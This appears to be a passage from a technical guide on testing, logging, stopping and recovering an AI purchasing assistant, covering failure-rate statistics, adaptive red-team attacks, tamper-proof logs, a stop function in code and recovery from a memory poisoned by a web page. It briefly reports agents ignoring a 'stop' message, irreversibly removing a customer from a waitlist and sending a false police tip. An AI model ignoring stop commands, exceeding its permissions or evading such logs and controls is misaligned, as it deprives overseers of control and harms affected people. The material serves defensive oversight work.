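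- When Inspect compacts again, it summarises only what came after the existing summary. A harness that summarises its old summaries again may lose more rules.

The provider's own compaction uses a provider-specific format, so a text search may not find the rule. The tester then has to rely on the agent's behaviour. Results from Inspect apply to Inspect's compaction, so the company still has to repeat the tests in its own harness.

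Two orders rarely collide by chance, so a concurrency test should pause both after they read the budget and then release them together. To test restarts, the tester can kill the process after each of the eight steps in the request loop and resume it. The harness should also recover from a crash within the execution step, after the supplier accepts an order but before the harness receives the result. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends chaos testing, which means causing such failures deliberately.

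Four history lengths, four compaction counts, three levels of concurrency and eight restart points make 384 combinations. Running each 299 times would take 114,816 runs. Most of these runs are unnecessary because the budget and the ledger are ordinary code. The tester can check them once per combination with scripted model replies, and repeat runs only where the model's choice affects the result.

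### What zero failures proves

If an agent's true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This rewrites, in terms of the failure rate, the exact bound that *A modified rule of three for the one-sided binomial confidence interval* (Turpin, Patin and colleagues, 2023) gives for a test with no failures. For more than a few dozen runs, 3/n is a good approximation.

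| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Unapproved orders at that rate, out of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | About 12,600 |
| 27 | 10.5% | About 2,100 |
| 299 | Just under 1% | About 200 |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% | About 20 |

GLM-5.1 broke no rules in the 27 runs that Chen gave it after compaction, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in ten. That limit is an average over nine rules, each tested in three runs. For the $100 purchase limit alone, three runs without a violation rule out only failure rates above 63%.

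Pooling results across models causes a similar problem. In Chen's larger repetition, agents with pinned rules had no violations in 270 runs, but each of the five models had only 54 runs, so the upper bound on any one model's violation rate is 5.4%.

Repeating a test until it passes can also mislead a team. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 299 runs in a row. If the team tries ten such batches and reports only the best, the chance of reporting a clean batch rises to 40%. The team should set the number of runs in advance and restart the count after a fix. To tolerate one failure and still keep the 95% upper bound on the failure rate below 1%, it needs 473 runs.

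The runs must also be independent. If 299 runs replay only ten recorded sessions, failures may depend mostly on which sessions the tester picked. In the worst case, the 299 runs provide no more information than ten independent runs, and the bound is 26%.

#### Why the calculation fails against an attacker

The bound applies to future requests only if they resemble the tests. An attacker deliberately chooses requests that differ from the tests, and uses each failed attempt to improve the next one.

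Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 27 clean runs under Chen's fixed attack, which gives an upper bound of 10.5% on that attack's success rate. Chen's search for a stronger attack reached 65% on the company policies. Running the fixed attack 299 times would have lowered the bound without revealing the danger from stronger attacks.

NIST's centre for AI standards reached a similar conclusion from its own tests of agent hijacking. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reports the centre's finding that evaluations have to adapt to anticipate unknown weaknesses. For the office assistant, a red team should be able to study each result and change its approach. If it finds nothing in 40 hours, the company should report only that, because 40 hours of searching doesn't establish a failure rate, and limits enforced in code matter more here than another thousand test runs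 without a failure.

### What to log

Suppose the company receives forty headsets and a bill for $1,400. The manager may have approved forty, or the prompt may have shown four and the order changed afterwards. To find out, an investigator needs these records, all linked to the same call:

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The exact context sent to the model, and the model's reply | Had the model received the purchase rule, and what did it ask for? |
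| The text before and after each compaction | Did the summary drop the rule or change the task? |
| Rule versions | What was the spending limit at the time? |
| State version | Had the price or the supplier's status changed since the approval? |
| The approval, including the prompt shown | What did the manager agree to? |
| The arguments executed and the supplier's response | What did the company order? |

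The context has to be the text that the harness sent, because rebuilding it later from the session database can produce different text, especially if someone has altered the database.

The agent must not be able to edit these records. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that in October 2026 NIST also recommended a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter, but acknowledged that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten of its principles.

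Logs from other systems, such as the supplier's order history and the login service's records, can show what the assistant did even if its own log is wrong. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga points out in TechRadar that the October practices cover monitoring of the model, harness, host and network but not of identities and access tokens. This gap matters, even though a security vendor has an interest in finding such gaps.

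Full logs take up a lot of space. A task with 51 model calls averaging 60,000 tokens sends about 3 million tokens, or roughly 12 megabytes of text. Most of that text is repeated, because each call resends the history. The harness can store every message once and record which messages each call included and in what order.

The log's privacy risk is harder to reduce. The log contains copies of employees' emails, customers' details and anything pasted in by mistake, and deleting a conversation from the assistant doesn't delete those copies. The company can encrypt the text with a separate key for each session, record who reads it and destroy the key when the retention period ends. It can keep call numbers, rule versions and keyed digests for longer. An investigator can use a keyed digest to check whether a known text was sent, but not to recover deleted text.

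A short retention period protects privacy but may destroy evidence before anyone looks for it. TechRadar cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police in Philadelphia. The tip went undetected for 72 days, by which time a log kept for 30 days would have been deleted. One compromise is to keep the full text of a session for six months if the agent bought something or sent email, and for much less time otherwise.

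### Stopping the agent from outside the conversation

A chat message that says "stop" is just more input for the model, which may ignore it, as Yue's agent did. The message may also have to wait for a running tool call to finish. The company needs a stop button that works through a separate supervising program with its own credentials.

Killing the assistant's main process may not be enough. Suppose the employee presses stop when one order is with the supplier, two are in a queue and a second agent is comparing desks. The queue's worker and the second agent are separate processes, so both would carry on. A stop command therefore has to reach all of them:

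```python
def stop(session_id, operator):
    require_permission(operator, "stop", session_id)
    control.block(session_id)           # every tool checks this first
    supervisor.freeze(session_id)       # includes any second agent
    credentials.suspend(session_id)
    queue.cancel(session_id)
    approvals.void(session_id)
    return ledger.unconfirmed(session_id)
```

The function blocks the tools first because the other steps take time. It freezes the processes instead of killing them so investigators can examine their memory. The last line lists actions that have already reached someone outside the company, such as the order with the supplier, because no stop command can undo them.

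Suspending credentials doesn't always take effect immediately. Some services accept a signed access token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. A token that lasts an hour could keep working for up to an hour after the stop. Using tokens that last five minutes reduces the problem. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can exploit an old "allow" decision, and recommends checking authorisation for every request.

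The stop button needs its own test. The tester presses it at random moments, including during slow tool calls, and the test fails if any dummy tool starts a new action more than, say, two seconds after the press.

#### How much to stop

Stopping the whole system is simple but expensive. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations that can't observe or contain an AI incident may suspend it unnecessarily. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends preparing a decision tree in advance that shows what a company can isolate without breaking production. He also recommends listing every role, key and service account the system uses, so the company knows what to revoke.

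For the office assistant, the company might choose to stop one session, all purchases or the whole service. If nobody knows which sessions are affected, it can block purchases for everyone while employees keep searching for products. The assistant should also stop automatically in some cases. The Vanguard USA reports that the US practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity. The harness should therefore hold all purchases and outgoing email if the log stops accepting entries.

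### Recovering from an incident

Government guidance covers much of the recovery process. The October practices are mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, but National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that they can also apply to companies that deploy agents. The practices define a "control incident" to exclude actions caused by prompt injection, which count as instructed by an attacker. A company should still use the same process for these actions, since it may not know the cause until the investigation ends.

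National Law Review overlooks the Australian-led guidance from May, which CISA and the NSA co-wrote, when it also calls the document the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of agents. The Australian-led guidance is more useful to a deployer because it addresses operators directly and tells them to test their incident response procedures. Its advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is strict. An assistant that buys catalogue items within limits set in code might qualify, but an agent with general access to payments would not.

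More detailed US guidance is still being developed. As of its October 20, 2026 update, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists its control sets for single agents and groups of agents as proposed.

Suppose the company discovers on October 12 that the assistant has been ordering the wrong headset. On October 5 it saved a false product number from a web page, and managers have approved several orders without noticing. The company recovers in this order:

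1. **Stop.** An administrator blocks purchases in every session, because nobody yet knows how far the product number has spread.

2. **Preserve evidence.** Before changing anything else, the company copies the sessions, memories, ledger, approvals and logs to storage that the assistant can't write to. Restoring a backup first could overwrite the only proof of where the number came from.

3. **Revoke.** The stop command suspended the assistant's credentials. The company now replaces any keys or passwords that appeared in an affected context, and cancels standing approvals that relied on the false number.

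4. **Find the affected sessions and memories.** The investigator starts with the false memory and finds every context that contained it, then everything those sessions saved, and then every context that contained any of that. If six sessions read the memory and one of their own notes reached two more, there are eight to review. Some may have ignored the number. Without a log of the contexts, though, the company would have to suspect every session since October 5.

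5. **Restore a trusted version.** If the records of origin are complete, the company can delete only the affected memories and keep the rest of the week's work. Otherwise it restores the copy from October 4. The harness will refuse this copy at first, because its rollback check can't distinguish a legitimate restoration from an attack. An administrator has to sign the old contents as a new version.

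6. **Reapply current permissions.** The restored copy may contain permissions that the company has since revoked. Current rules, supplier suspensions, used approval numbers and completed calls must come from the latest verified records, or finished orders could run again.

7. **Undo external effects where possible.** Staff cancel orders that haven't shipped and return headsets that have arrived. They can't unsend an email, so they send a correction. A person should approve each cancellation, since a mistaken one could remove a good order.

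Some of an agent's actions can't be undone, so a human needs to approve them beforehand. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user and removed another customer from a waiting list, but couldn't reverse the removal.

Under the US practices, operators should confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown controls work before restarting agents. The company should then rerun the four tests and add one based on this incident, to check that a false product number in memory cannot reach the buying tool without confirmation. It can reopen purchases to a few employees and watch their orders before it restores access for everyone.
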